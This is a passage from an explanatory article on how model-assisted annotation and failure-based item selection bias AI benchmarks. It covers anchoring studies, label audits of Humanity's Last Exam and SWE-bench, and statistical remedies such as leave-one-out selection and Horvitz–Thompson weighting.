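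This doesn't prove that the unassisted labels were better. With 20 labels to consider, people may have missed some that applied, and seeing the model's answer may have reminded them. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which covers labelling speakers' attributes, gives an example in which annotators missed that the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" was a sign that the speaker was vegetarian, but a model detected it. The model's score rises whether annotators correct their own oversight or accept the model's mistake, and Schroeder and colleagues had no independent way to tell which had happened.

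The task also left a lot of room for influence, because crowdworkers agreed only poorly to moderately on most labels before they saw any suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues caution that specialists might defer to a model less.

### Trained annotators and grammar

An older experiment, reported in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016), used better-trained annotators and a task with detailed rules. It studied parsers, programs that work out how the words in a sentence depend on one another. The five annotators were students, most of them linguistics majors, who had trained for two months and then spent five months labelling sentences.

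The researchers made three sets of labels for 360 sentences. For the first set, one student labelled each sentence from scratch and another reviewed the result. For the other two, students corrected the output of two parsers, Turbo and RBG. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a program had produced the labels they saw. For each word, a parser identifies the word it depends on and the type of relation. The scores below give the share of words for which the parser got both right.

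| Parser | Labels made by people | Labels corrected from Turbo's output | Labels corrected from RBG's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbo | 82.3% | 89.2% | 84.4% |
| RBG | 82.1% | 84.9% | 87.9% |

The parsers scored almost equally against the human-made labels. Each gained 6 or 7 points when annotators made the labels by correcting its own output, and 2 or 3 points when they corrected the other parser's. A benchmark built by correcting Turbo's output would raise both parsers' scores, but would put Turbo about 4 points ahead of an equally good rival.

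The students also labelled each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. The programs were already about 95% accurate at this, and their scores rose by only about 2 points when the students made the reference labels by correcting the programs' output. But this removed roughly half of the programs' apparent errors, so a small gain in points can reflect a strong bias toward the program's answers.

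Unlike Schroeder and colleagues, Berzak and colleagues also checked which labels were better. Where the labels differed, a student who hadn't worked on the sentence ranked them without knowing their source. The students preferred the human-made label to the one corrected from Turbo's output in 62% to 64% of cases, depending on the type of label, and to the one corrected from RBG's output in 57% to 61%.

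The judges' preference was 74% to 85% when a reviewer had approved something that only one parser had proposed, compared with 52% to 58% when both parsers had proposed the same label. The advantage a parser gains over its rival therefore seems to come largely from real mistakes that reviewers approved. The smaller gain that both parsers share may partly reflect cases in which either answer is defensible.

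A well-known 1993 study for the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences, found that correcting a program's output was faster than labelling from scratch and gave better labels. Berzak and colleagues found instead that labels made from scratch were better, probably in part because they had a second person review them.

### Experts and factual questions

Experts also favour the model's answer after seeing it when the right answer is partly a matter of judgment. Ionescu, Ráduly and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician-Guided Deep Learning Segmentation of Skull Base Pneumatization on Computed Tomography*, trained models to outline two air-filled regions of the skull on CT scans. They measured the overlap between outlines with the Dice score, which uses the same formula as F1 but counts small blocks of the image instead of quotes.

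For the mastoid, the region behind the ear, the model scored .95 to .97 against outlines that two clinical experts made by correcting its own, but .81 against outlines that the same experts drew without seeing the model's. For the sphenoid sinus, deep in the skull, it scored .93 to .94 against the corrected outlines and .83 to .85 against the blind ones. Ionescu and colleagues at first treated the comparison with corrected outlines as validation. They added the blind outlines while revising the paper, and now treat the comparison with those as the main test.

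The experts also agreed more with each other when they both corrected the model's outline: their mastoid outlines overlapped by .95, compared with .80 when they worked independently. This high agreement came largely from their shared starting point, so it is weaker evidence of reliable labels than agreement between annotators usually is.

The size of the difference is uncertain because the blind comparisons used only eight mastoid and ten sphenoid cases, compared with 28 and 17 for the corrected outlines. Most disagreements were also within about 2 mm of the boundary, where an expert could reasonably accept the model's line.

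*False Confidence* (2026) avoids the first problem by scoring the same outlines of neck bones in 76 images against two sets of labels. The outlines scored .897 against experts' labels and .973 against another model's uncorrected labels. The choice of labels also changed the results of a fairness audit. None of the 63 comparisons between patient groups was statistically significant with the experts' labels, but 11 were with the other model's labels, all of them between age groups.

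Anchoring seems much weaker when annotators only have to find a fact in a text. In *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification*, two annotators marked identifying details in pathology reports. Starting from a program's output made them faster and had little effect on quality, though the paper warns that a worse program could do harm.

In Chow, Chang and colleagues' *Digital Registrar* (2026), two pathologists extracted details such as tumour type and stage from 893 pathology reports, starting from a language model's drafts. They also labelled 196 of the reports without the drafts. The researchers compared the pathologists' agreement with and without the drafts using kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. On average, the drafts raised kappa by only 0.015, and in 72 of 93 comparisons kappa didn't change.

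Chow and colleagues conclude that the drafts don't systematically anchor the pathologists. The result is reassuring, but it measures whether the pathologists agreed with each other, not how often they agreed with the model. If both pathologists accepted a mistake in the draft that neither would have made without it, their agreement would stay the same and the model's score would rise. Scoring the model against both sets of labels for the 196 reports would be a more direct test.

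Average effects may also understate the effect on the items that builders select. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where language models agreed, and 60% of the time on texts where the models disagreed. Disagreement sampling therefore tends to pick items on which even experts have no firm shared answer, and a suggestion is likely to influence annotators more on those items than on a typical one.

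### When writers benefit from the model's mistakes

In model-in-the-loop collection, writers also see the model's answer, but they have a reason to reject it. For *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers to write statements that either followed from a passage or didn't. After writing each statement, the worker saw the model's prediction and earned a bonus if the model was wrong and other people confirmed the label.

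Suppose a physician writing a version of the pneumonia item describes the patient as "a little vague". Some physicians would count this as confusion and others wouldn't. Adding the point for confusion and leaving it out are both defensible, so a writer who has seen the model's answer can choose whichever label makes that answer wrong. Bowman warned in his 2022 talk that common collection interfaces make it easy to skew subjective judgments in this way, even by accident.

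Wallace and colleagues guarded against bad labels by having other workers label each statement without seeing the writer's label. They kept a statement if three people agreed on the label or, failing that, if four out of five did. This check removed 30% of the statements from writers who had no model to beat, 35% from those working against a fixed model and 37% from those working against one the researchers kept updating. The difference could mean that writers submit more debatable statements when they try to beat a model, though harder statements would also cause more disagreement.

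Independent checks like these should catch most plainly wrong labels, but they can't make the treatment of debatable items even-handed. Suppose writers give 100 statements labels that differ from the model's answers, and each checker is equally likely to choose either label. Under Wallace and colleagues' rule, the checkers would settle on the writer's label for about 22 statements and the model's answer for another 22, and fail to agree on the rest.

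Wallace and colleagues were collecting training data, so they also kept statements that the model got right. A benchmark of only failures would keep the 22 that count against the model and drop the 22 in its favour. The model would then score 0% on items where its answer was as good as the label, even though the checkers had been fair.

### How to blind annotators

The most basic step is to hide the model's answer from annotators, along with anything that hints at it, such as the model's confidence or explanation. The same applies to the existing label if a model helped to produce it. *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service* describes a strict version for 229 CT scans. Two senior radiologists reviewed every scan without seeing the AI's output or the earlier readers' reports. They looked at the AI's output only afterwards, to analyse its errors.

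Builders also need to hide why they chose each item. If annotators see that a yes/no item is labelled "yes" and know that the model disagreed with the label, they can infer that the model answered "no". Even without seeing the label, annotators who know that a strong model failed every item may suspect a trick and distrust the obvious answer.

Annotators may guess the reason anyway if every item is contested, so builders should mix in items that they didn't select for disagreement. In the earlier benchmark of 1,000 yes/no items, they could shuffle the 180 disagreements with the 200 randomly chosen agreements needed to estimate shared errors. Fewer than half of the items would then be contested, and an item's position in the list wouldn't show whether it was one of them.

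Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, did something similar with 50 knee X-rays. A radiologist and two trainees graded them for arthritis without seeing the existing labels, the AI's predictions or one another's grades. The researchers added ten images, with an emphasis on borderline cases, so the graders wouldn't think only in terms of healthy or diseased.

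Showing annotators the model's answer can reveal an oversight. Builders who want to do this can have annotators record a first judgment before they see the answer, as the annotators in *WhoSaidIt* did. Builders should keep that judgment even if the annotator later changes it, because anchoring can affect the revised labels. They can then score the model against both sets of labels and see how much the revisions raised its score.

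*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher, 2022) compared radiologists who saw an AI's findings from the start with others who had to make a provisional decision first, and found that the provisional decision did not lengthen the task. Working entirely without a model's draft can take much longer. In the skull study, correcting the model's outlines took over 80% less time than drawing new ones, which is a good reason to draw outlines from scratch for only some cases.

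Builders who use a second model as the adjudicator should blind it too. Duricic (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, gave language models an earlier verdict along with the material to judge. In a test with human-labelled industry data, seeing the verdict blocked 48% of the corrections the models would otherwise have made, and changed about 10% of their correct judgments to the verdict's wrong label. Telling the models to disregard the verdict didn't reduce the overall effect, although it improved their accuracy somewhat in that test.

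### What blinding can't fix

Blinding protects the labels from the model's influence, but it doesn't change which items are in the benchmark. If builders keep only the items a model failed, its score on them stays low even when blinded experts label every item perfectly. In *WhoSaidIt*, people made their first judgments independently. An expert later reviewed a subset of the labels but focused on disagreements, so shared mistakes were less likely to be reviewed.

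Blinding also does not remove errors that people and models share. The AI in Baltay and colleagues' study was trained on labels from the same public collection as the test images. Of 25 images that the collection labelled healthy, the blinded readers judged five to show arthritis and 14 to be borderline. If the AI had learned to call such images healthy, anyone who followed it would get credit for agreeing with a doubtful label.

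The researchers tested this with 51 high-school students, who graded the X-rays with and without the AI's help. Measured against the collection's labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% without help to 65.3% with it. Much of this apparent benefit came from the borderline images. On the 27 images that the blinded readers considered clear, accuracy against the readers' grades rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

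But blinded readers can also share a bias. These three gave the images more severe grades overall than those in the collection, and Baltay and colleagues can't rule out that the two groups used different thresholds. The readers also agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.18 on the full five-grade scale. After discussion, they put 23 of the 50 images in the borderline grade, where neither "healthy" nor "arthritic" is clearly the right label.

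## Are the selected cases hard or just mislabelled?

When builders keep the items a model failed, they also keep most of the items with wrong labels, because a correct answer to such an item is scored as a failure. If the pneumonia item is labelled 2 but the correct answer is 3, a model that answers 3 is marked wrong, and the item enters the benchmark as a hard case.

### How a few wrong labels become many

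Suppose 50 of the 1,000 items in a pool have wrong labels, and the selecting model answers 90% of the other 950 correctly. It gets 95 of those wrong. If it never gives the same wrong answer as the label, it is also marked wrong on all 50 mislabelled items. Mislabelled items then make up 50 of its 145 apparent failures, or about 34%, compared with 5% of the pool.

With a better model, the share is higher. A model that gets 98% of the correctly labelled items right misses only 19 of them, so 50 of its 69 apparent failures, or about 72%, are mislabelled. In general,

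share of failures mislabelled = e ÷ (e + (1 − e) × (1 − a))

where e is the share of wrong labels in the pool and a is the model's accuracy on the correctly labelled items. A perfect model would fail only the mislabelled items.

Keeping only the items that several models fail has a similar effect. If two models each get 90% of the correctly labelled items right and their errors are independent, they share only about 10 errors among the 950, so about 84% of the items both models fail are mislabelled. Real models' errors overlap, so the true share would be lower, but still above 34%.

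These figures are too high because they assume that the model never matches a wrong label, when models and labellers share some mistakes. If the model repeats the label's mistake on 15 of the 50 mislabelled items, those 15 are scored as correct and are not selected. The mislabelled share then falls from 34% to 27% for the weaker model and from 72% to 65% for the stronger one.

Cases selected by a stronger model therefore need stricter checking. Suppose the builders want at most 5% of the finished benchmark to be mislabelled, and their checkers never remove a sound item. The checkers then have to catch 45 of the 50 wrong labels if the 90% model selected the cases, and 49 if the 98% model did.

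### What the wrong labels do to scores

A model that always gives the right answer is still marked wrong on every mislabelled item. It would score 66% on the 145 failures of the 90% model and only 28% on the 69 failures of the 98% model. Someone unaware of the wrong labels might conclude from these scores that it still needed a lot of improvement.

Wrong labels can also put a worse model ahead. Suppose a second model gets 76 of the 95 sound items right and matches the wrong label on 25 of the 50 mislabelled ones. It scores 101 out of 145, or 70%, and beats the model that is always right. It might match those labels because it shares the labeller's misconception, or because the wrong answers were in its training data.

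### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* was likely to include mislabelled questions, since its questions reached reviewers only after leading models had failed them. If contributors had the wrong answer in 3% of their 70,000 attempts, and the models never matched those answers, the 2,100 faulty questions would have made up 16% of the 13,000 that reached reviewers. The reviewers were unlikely to catch them all, because Phan and colleagues gave them at most five minutes to check a solution.

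In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, published a review of the exam's chemistry and biology questions. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading*, FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and found that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading when judged against published research. It also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks. A conflict with published research is good reason to doubt a label but doesn't prove it wrong, because papers can be mistaken too.

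In response, the organisers, Phan and colleagues, reported two audits of 300 questions and estimated that experts disagree with about 15.4% of the exam's answers. For biology, chemistry and health, they put the figure at 18%, or 25% if a single expert's disagreement counts. Much of the gap between their 18% and FutureHouse's 29% could therefore come from how much evidence each group required to count an answer as faulty. The organisers also announced HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam that they would keep updating.

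*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project at the Chinese company Alibaba, is the largest correction so far and covers all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and the accompanying explanation. Several models also attempted each question eight times, to flag cases where they differed sharply from the label. A second group of experts made the final decisions and approved 668 questions unchanged. Two teams independently proposed corrections to the questions that seemed repairable, and the final reviewers chose or combined these to produce 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are still uncertain.

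Some of the 1,143 revisions corrected only the explanation, which doesn't affect scores, so the revisions don't show that 46% of the labels were wrong. To measure the effect on scores, Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text questions, and looked separately at the ones whose wording or answer had been changed.

| Model | All text questions, original | All text questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
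|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Judging by the gains, about a quarter of the text questions seem to have had a fault in the wording or the answer that mattered. If a model's score differs only on the changed questions, its gain on all the questions equals its gain on those times their share of the total. That share is 26% for GPT-5.2 (9.95 points divided by 38.04) and almost the same for most of the other models. Some of the uncertain questions probably have faults too.

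After correction, every model did better on the changed questions than on the exam as a whole. This would be expected if many of those questions had passed the screening because they were mislabelled and were never especially hard. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by almost 5 points on the original versions of these questions but trailed it by almost 4 on the corrected ones. Some of Gemini's original lead may have come from matching wrong labels, though unclear wording could also have affected the two models differently.

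These gains may be somewhat too large, because models helped find the faults and suggest repairs, and their suggestions may have anchored the experts. Alibaba also makes the Qwen models, but the corrections did not obviously favour them. Qwen3-Max gained 34 points on the changed questions, near the middle of the range for the seven models with published results.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

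In SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a software project and a description of a problem, and has to change the code to fix it. Automated tests that the model can't see determine whether it succeeded. These tests serve as the label, so a faulty test can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong.

The benchmark's builders had already tried to remove such faults. In 2024, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the builders kept 500. But OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they found.

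They judged 59.4% of the 138 tasks to be seriously flawed. In 35.5%, the tests required details of the code that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests, for example, required a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

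The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, where tests that reject correct solutions are bound to be more common. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks, on which o3's solutions regularly passed the tests. If none of those were flawed, the 82 flawed tasks would make up 16% of the benchmark, and o3 would have often failed only 56 of the 418 sound tasks, or 13%. Even so, most of the tasks it often failed were flawed, which is the same concentration as in the 1,000-item example.

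Epoch AI had earlier estimated in *SWE-bench Verified* that 5–10% of the whole benchmark was faulty. OpenAI's 16% is higher even with every unaudited task treated as sound, so probably either the two groups differed in what they counted as a fault or Epoch AI missed some faults.

A test can also be too lenient, and an audit of failures will find few of those cases. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of projects in the benchmark to review solutions to 95 of its 500 tasks. All of the solutions had passed the tests, but the maintainers would have refused to merge many of them into their projects. Maintainers can refuse working code because it is badly written, so the refusals don't show how many of the solutions failed to fix the problem.

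Error rates are easy to misread when they refer to different groups of tasks. After the February audit, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a later audit of that benchmark, in which an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks and five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The engineers found 249 tasks broken, while a separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. That 30% is a share of all the tasks, whereas the 59.4% reported for SWE-bench Verified is a share of only the audited ones. As a share of all its tasks, the figure for SWE-bench Verified is at least 16%, so SWE-bench Pro may well have more faults.

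The February audit also found that models can pass flawed tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software. A model that hadn't been trained on that version could write an equally good fix and fail.

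If the 82 flawed tasks were impossible without such knowledge or a lucky guess, a good programmer could score at most about 84%. Claude Mythos Preview had scored about 94% by mid-2026, according to the online notes *SWE Bench*. It must then have passed at least about 50 of the flawed tasks, so its last 10 points are poor evidence of programming skill.

### Telling hard, ambiguous and mislabelled items apart

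A model's apparent failures include three kinds of item. On a hard item, the label is right and the model is wrong. An ambiguous item has more than one defensible answer or omits information needed to answer it. On a mislabelled item, the question is clear but the recorded answer is wrong.

Builders can tell them apart by having several experts answer each item independently, without seeing the label or the model's answer.

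| Kind of item | Version of the pneumonia item | What the experts usually do |
|---|---|---|
| Truly hard | The label is 3 and the model answers 2 | Agree with the label |
| Ambiguous | The patient is "a little vague" and the label is 3 | Split between 2 and 3, or say they need more information |
| Mislabelled | The label is 2 and the model answers 3 | Agree with each other on 3 |

Selection also concentrates ambiguous items. If two answers are equally defensible, a model may miss the label half the time. The item is then five times as likely to survive as one the model gets right 90% of the time. This may partly explain why annotators agreed less on the items that survived the strongest filters in Phang and colleagues' experiment.

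Experts can also split on a hard item, because some of them get it wrong. Asking them to explain their answers and look up what they need usually helps show why they disagree. If they then settle on one answer, the item was probably hard, but if they still disagree because they read the question differently, it is ambiguous. The engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Pro needed to make a similar distinction, since a vague description is fair if the surrounding code makes the intended solution clear.

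Some cases are difficult to classify as either hard or mislabelled. In one technique, a language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. A question in *Humanity's Last Exam* was how often the second model accepts the draft if the two models are identical. The original answer was slightly less than always, because of small numerical differences in how the hardware runs them. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to always, which is correct in theory, and classed the original as an error. But someone thinking of real hardware could defend the original answer, so the question might be better described as ambiguous.

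The number of experts who must object before an item is removed also matters. Suppose three experts each answer the 145 apparent failures, and each has an 80% chance of getting a sound item right. If one dissent is enough to remove an item, they will remove about 46 of the 95 sound items along with the mislabelled ones. If two dissents are needed, they will remove only about 10 of the sound items. A one-dissent rule can therefore discard many of the truly hard items the builders were looking for.

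Proper checking takes far more time than most builders allow. In *Every Benchmark is Broken*, jonathanpgabor reports that people spent an average of three hours reviewing each task in Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark for coding agents. At that rate, reviewing all 2,500 questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* once would take 7,500 hours, compared with about 208 hours at five minutes each. The SWE-bench Verified audit needed at least 828 separate reviews to cover 138 tasks.

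A model can reduce the work of a first pass. jonathanpgabor asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rate how well the tests covered each Terminal-Bench 2 task, and it gave low ratings to 15, even though the tasks had already received hours of human review. Two of the 15 were false alarms, and jonathanpgabor didn't have the expertise to assess another three.

That shortage of expertise is harder to fix than a shortage of time. Zhai and colleagues could determine whether most of the doubtful answers in mathematics and biology were right or wrong, but they had to leave roughly two thirds to three quarters of those in physics, engineering and the humanities uncertain. They have published the uncertain questions and noted what kind of specialist each one needs.

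## Which remedies remove the bias?

The selection itself causes bias, even if the labels are correct and the annotators are blinded. Some remedies only make the comparison between models fairer, while others recover each model's accuracy on the whole candidate pool.

### Testing more models and excluding the selecting one

The easiest step is to run more models on the finished benchmark and see whether the selecting model does worse than models that usually score about the same. This works only if some of the other models make errors unrelated to its own. In the earlier example, a second model with the same hard items scored 40% on the kept failures, just as the selecting model did on a rerun. A leaderboard with only those two models would show no gap. Adding the model with unrelated errors, which scored 70%, would reveal one.

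*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, shows that comparison with a few unrelated models can reveal little about selection bias. The paper kept a harmful question only if models from at least two of five families had refused it, which could raise those families' safety scores. It compared 15 models from the five families with three models from families not used in the selection, Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2. On a ten-point scale, the three outside models averaged 6.17. Claude and GPT models averaged about 8.8, Qwen models 6.3, and Gemini and DeepSeek models about 5.6.

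This doesn't look like an equal boost to all five families, and the difference between the two groups of models wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.30). But another calculation put the average difference between 0.03 and 2.11 points, and the builders acknowledge that the test has little power with three outside models. We can't tell from their averages whether Claude and GPT models are safer or the selection helped them.

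Leaving out the models that helped select the cases removes the most distorted scores, but the scores of related models are still affected. Eltahir and colleagues excluded the three models that had screened their reading questions. All three came from Google, so another Google model might well share their weaknesses.

Testing an outside model can also show whether a filter worked. Eltahir and colleagues removed about half of their questions as answerable without the passage. Qwen3-8B, which was not used in the filtering, still scored 33% on the remaining questions without seeing the passage, compared with 25% for guessing.

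*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports a much larger gap on a judicial examination. The filter removed questions that one model could answer from the options alone. On the 67.8% that remained, that model scored 20.4%, below chance, with the question hidden. GPT-5.6, which took no part in the selection, scored 51.5%. Anyone who saw only the selecting model's score would wrongly conclude that the options no longer gave the answers away.

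### Selecting with several models

When several models select the items, no single model's mistakes determine the benchmark. Suppose seven models each have 70% accuracy on 1,000 items, with unrelated errors, and the builders remove an item only if all seven get it right. That happens on about 8% of the items, so 918 remain. Each selecting model got 618 of these right, or 67%, while an outside model with the same accuracy and unrelated errors would score about 70%. The penalty is 3 points, compared with 70 if one model had selected the items alone and been scored on the same answers used for selection.

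The penalty is small here partly because the filter removes so few questions. Real models tend to find the same questions easy, so the same rule removes more. It removed 36% of the questions in OpenTWBench, where the outside model gained about 2 points relative to the selecting models.

Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, use a stricter version of this rule. They call an item easy only if seven models from different organisations all answer it correctly with more than 80% confidence. They remove a random 90% of the easy items and tag the rest so that researchers can identify them later. They also remove items that all seven models can answer without the question, and thin out groups of near-duplicates.

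This shortened ARC, a science test, by 69%, the academic exam MMLU by 43% and CommonsenseQA by 34%. The order of 29 models barely changed. Gupta and colleagues found a Kendall's tau (the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order) between 0.951 and 0.978, so only about 1% to 2.5% of the pairs changed places. However, the models differed widely in ability. The 11 listed individually scored from 52% to 84% on MMLU, and a penalty of a few points would rarely change the order of models that far apart.

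Gupta and colleagues also found that the choice of panel affects how much the filter removes. With random groups of four of the seven models, it removed 50% of MMLU on average, because four models agree more often than seven. They warn that mislabelled items may make up a larger share of the questions that remain. They tried to find the wrong labels automatically but did not get satisfactory results.

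Another approach is to use different models for selection and for scoring. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) generates prompts that test safety, privacy, hallucination and the refusal of harmless requests. For most of these tests, a "steering" panel of three small models helps a program write prompts of suitable difficulty. An "evaluation" panel of other models then answers the candidate prompts, and the program favours those that are hard and divide the panel. The published rankings come from a third panel, whose models had no part in either step.

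But the first two panels consist entirely of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, and the third includes newer models from all three families. These related models show no consistent penalty on the safety prompts. Of the 14 models listed, Qwen3.5-27B came third and Llama 3.3 70B came last.

Deniz and colleagues also repeated the process with a steering panel of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The new rankings correlated with the old ones with a tau of 0.928 for safety and 0.969 for hallucination. The three new steering models were also among the models ranked, but leaving them out of the hallucination comparison made almost no difference.

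This result is encouraging, as is the similar one von Arx and colleagues got when they rebuilt AutoBaxBench with different models. But Deniz and colleagues tried only one alternative panel, and they changed only the models that guided the writing. They kept the same evaluation panel, whose failures help decide which prompts enter the benchmark, so their check couldn't show how much the rankings depend on that panel's weaknesses.

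### Scoring each model on items chosen without it

In leave-one-out selection, the builders leave out each selecting model in turn, repeat the selection, and score that model on the items the others chose. Researchers who evaluate search engines have used a similar check since the 1990s.

*Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022) describes how this bias can arise in tests of search systems. In 1999, the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) compared systems on 50 topics and about 525,000 documents. Nobody could judge every document for every topic, so the organisers pooled the top 100 documents from each of 71 sets of results, had people judge those, and treated all other documents as irrelevant. This favours the systems that contributed to the pool, because a later system gets no credit for finding a relevant document outside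 it.

To estimate that advantage, researchers delete the relevant documents that only one participant's systems contributed, then rescore those systems as if they had arrived later. If those systems keep roughly the same rank, the collection should also be fair to new systems.

The 1999 collection did well on this check for fully automatic systems, and Voorhees and colleagues later tested it with search methods that hadn't existed when TREC built it. Assessors judged 3,842 more documents from five new sets of results and from old ones that had not contributed to the pool. Only 158 were relevant, and adding them barely changed the ranking, with a tau above 0.99. But Voorhees and colleagues warn that the deletion check can miss problems that none of the contributing systems reveals. Leave-one-out selection has the same limit. If all seven selecting models share a weakness, leaving out any one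 of them still produces a benchmark full of items that exploit it.

Remedies also need to account for related systems. *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (2023) reports a tau close to 0.99 after leaving out one set of results at a time. Because a team's submissions tend to be similar, the organisers also ran a stricter test that left out whole teams. The equivalent for AI benchmarks is to leave out all of a company's models, as in M-GATE.

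The bias matters more on some datasets than on others. In *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026) left out one family of search models at a time on four datasets, each with 55 pairs of systems to compare. This reversed the order of ten pairs on one dataset, eight on another, one on a third and none on the fourth. All 19 reversals disappeared when a language model judged the documents that each left-out family contributed.

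For AI benchmarks, leave-one-out selection can show how much each selecting model's own mistakes lower its score. In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, leaving out one of the seven selecting models removes the questions that only that model missed. The results for six of the seven models imply the following figures.

| Model left out | Questions only this model missed | Score on all published questions | Score on questions chosen without it |
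|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 191 | 46.9% | 52.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 97 | 53.0% | 56.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74 | 51.8% | 54.2% |
| gemma-4-31B | 63 | 59.0% | 61.3% |
| Nemotron-Super-120B | 53 | 54.3% | 56.1% |
| Mistral-Large-675B | 17 | 74.6% | 75.4% |

A panel spreads the penalty unevenly. The weakest model in the table lost 6 points and the strongest less than 1, because the weakest made more mistakes that no other model shared. This version of the check also doesn't exclude related models, so Gemma-3-27B still helps choose the questions for gemma-4-31B.

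Leave-one-out scores come from slightly different sets of questions, so they can't show which of two closely matched models is better. Nemotron led Gemma-3-27B by 0.8 points on the original 2,665 questions but trails it by 0.2 points in the last column. The scores also remain well below accuracy on the original questions. Llama got 66.2% of those right, and its leave-one-out score is lower mostly because the other models removed easy questions.

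The method also works only if builders can repeat the selection. In the search evaluation that *TREC Deep Learning Track* (2021) describes, a program used earlier judgments to decide which documents people should judge next. Deleting one team's documents wasn't enough, because the program might have found them anyway, so the researchers had to rerun the program. For a benchmark that people wrote against a model, repeating the selection would mean paying writers to start over with a different model.

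### Keeping a known share of the easy items

Builders can recover ordinary accuracy if they also keep a random sample of the items that the selecting model got right and record the sampling probability.

Suppose the selecting model fails 1,000 of the 10,000 items in a pool. The builders keep all 1,000 failures and a random 900 of the other 9,000 items, so the inclusion probability is 1 for a failure and 0.1 for a success. A second model gets 45% of the failures and 95% of the sampled successes right.

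| Items scored | Selecting model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 failures | 0% | 45% |
| 900 sampled successes | 100% | 95% |
| All 1,900, counted equally | 47% | 69% |
| All 1,900, weighted back to the pool | 90% | 90% |

The two models are equally accurate on the pool, but the second leads by 45 points on the failures alone. Adding the easy items without weights still leaves it 21 points ahead. To remove the gap, each sampled success has to count ten times, because it represents ten items in the pool. The second model then has 450 correct answers from the failures and 855 × 10 = 8,550 from the successes, or 9,000 out of 10,000. In general,

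estimated accuracy = (sum of c ÷ s over the selected items) ÷ N

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, s is the item's inclusion probability, and N is the number of items in the pool. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, and it dates from 1952. It works because an item that enters with probability s and counts 1 ÷ s times counts once on average, whatever s is. All items then have equal influence on the expected score, which removes the covariance that caused the bias. The same weighting made it possible to estimate shared errors from a sample of the items on which model and label agree.

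Weighting also corrects for regression to the mean. Suppose that on a rerun the selecting model gets 200 of its 1,000 failures right, because some were bad luck, and misses 20 of the 900 successes, because some were good luck. The weighted total is 200 + 880 × 10 = 9,000 out of 10,000, still 90%.

The weights make the score less precise if the builders keep too few easy items. With 900 sampled successes, the standard error of the second model's score is about 0.6 percentage points. An ordinary random sample of 1,900 items would be about as precise, but it would contain only about 190 of the selecting model's failures. The builders therefore get many more hard items without losing overall precision.

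Keeping only 90 successes would make each count 100 times, so one more wrong answer among them would lower the score by a point. The standard error would rise to about 2.1 points, compared with 0.9 for a random sample of the same size (1,090 items).

### Active testing

Researchers have developed this idea as active testing, introduced in *Active Testing* (2021). As in adversarial filtering, a model helps find the most useful items, but researchers then draw the items at random with unequal probabilities. Usually a second model that takes little compute to run, called a surrogate, estimates how badly the tested model will do on each item. Likely failures get a higher probability, and people label only the items drawn.

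Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, use a version of the weight for items drawn one at a time without replacement. If M is the number of items to draw from a pool of N, the mth item drawn has

weight = 1 + (N − M) ÷ (N − m) × (1 ÷ ((N − m + 1) × p) − 1)

where p is the probability of drawing that item from the N − m + 1 that were left. If all of them were equally likely, the weight is 1. In a large pool, an item with half that probability gets a weight of about 2.

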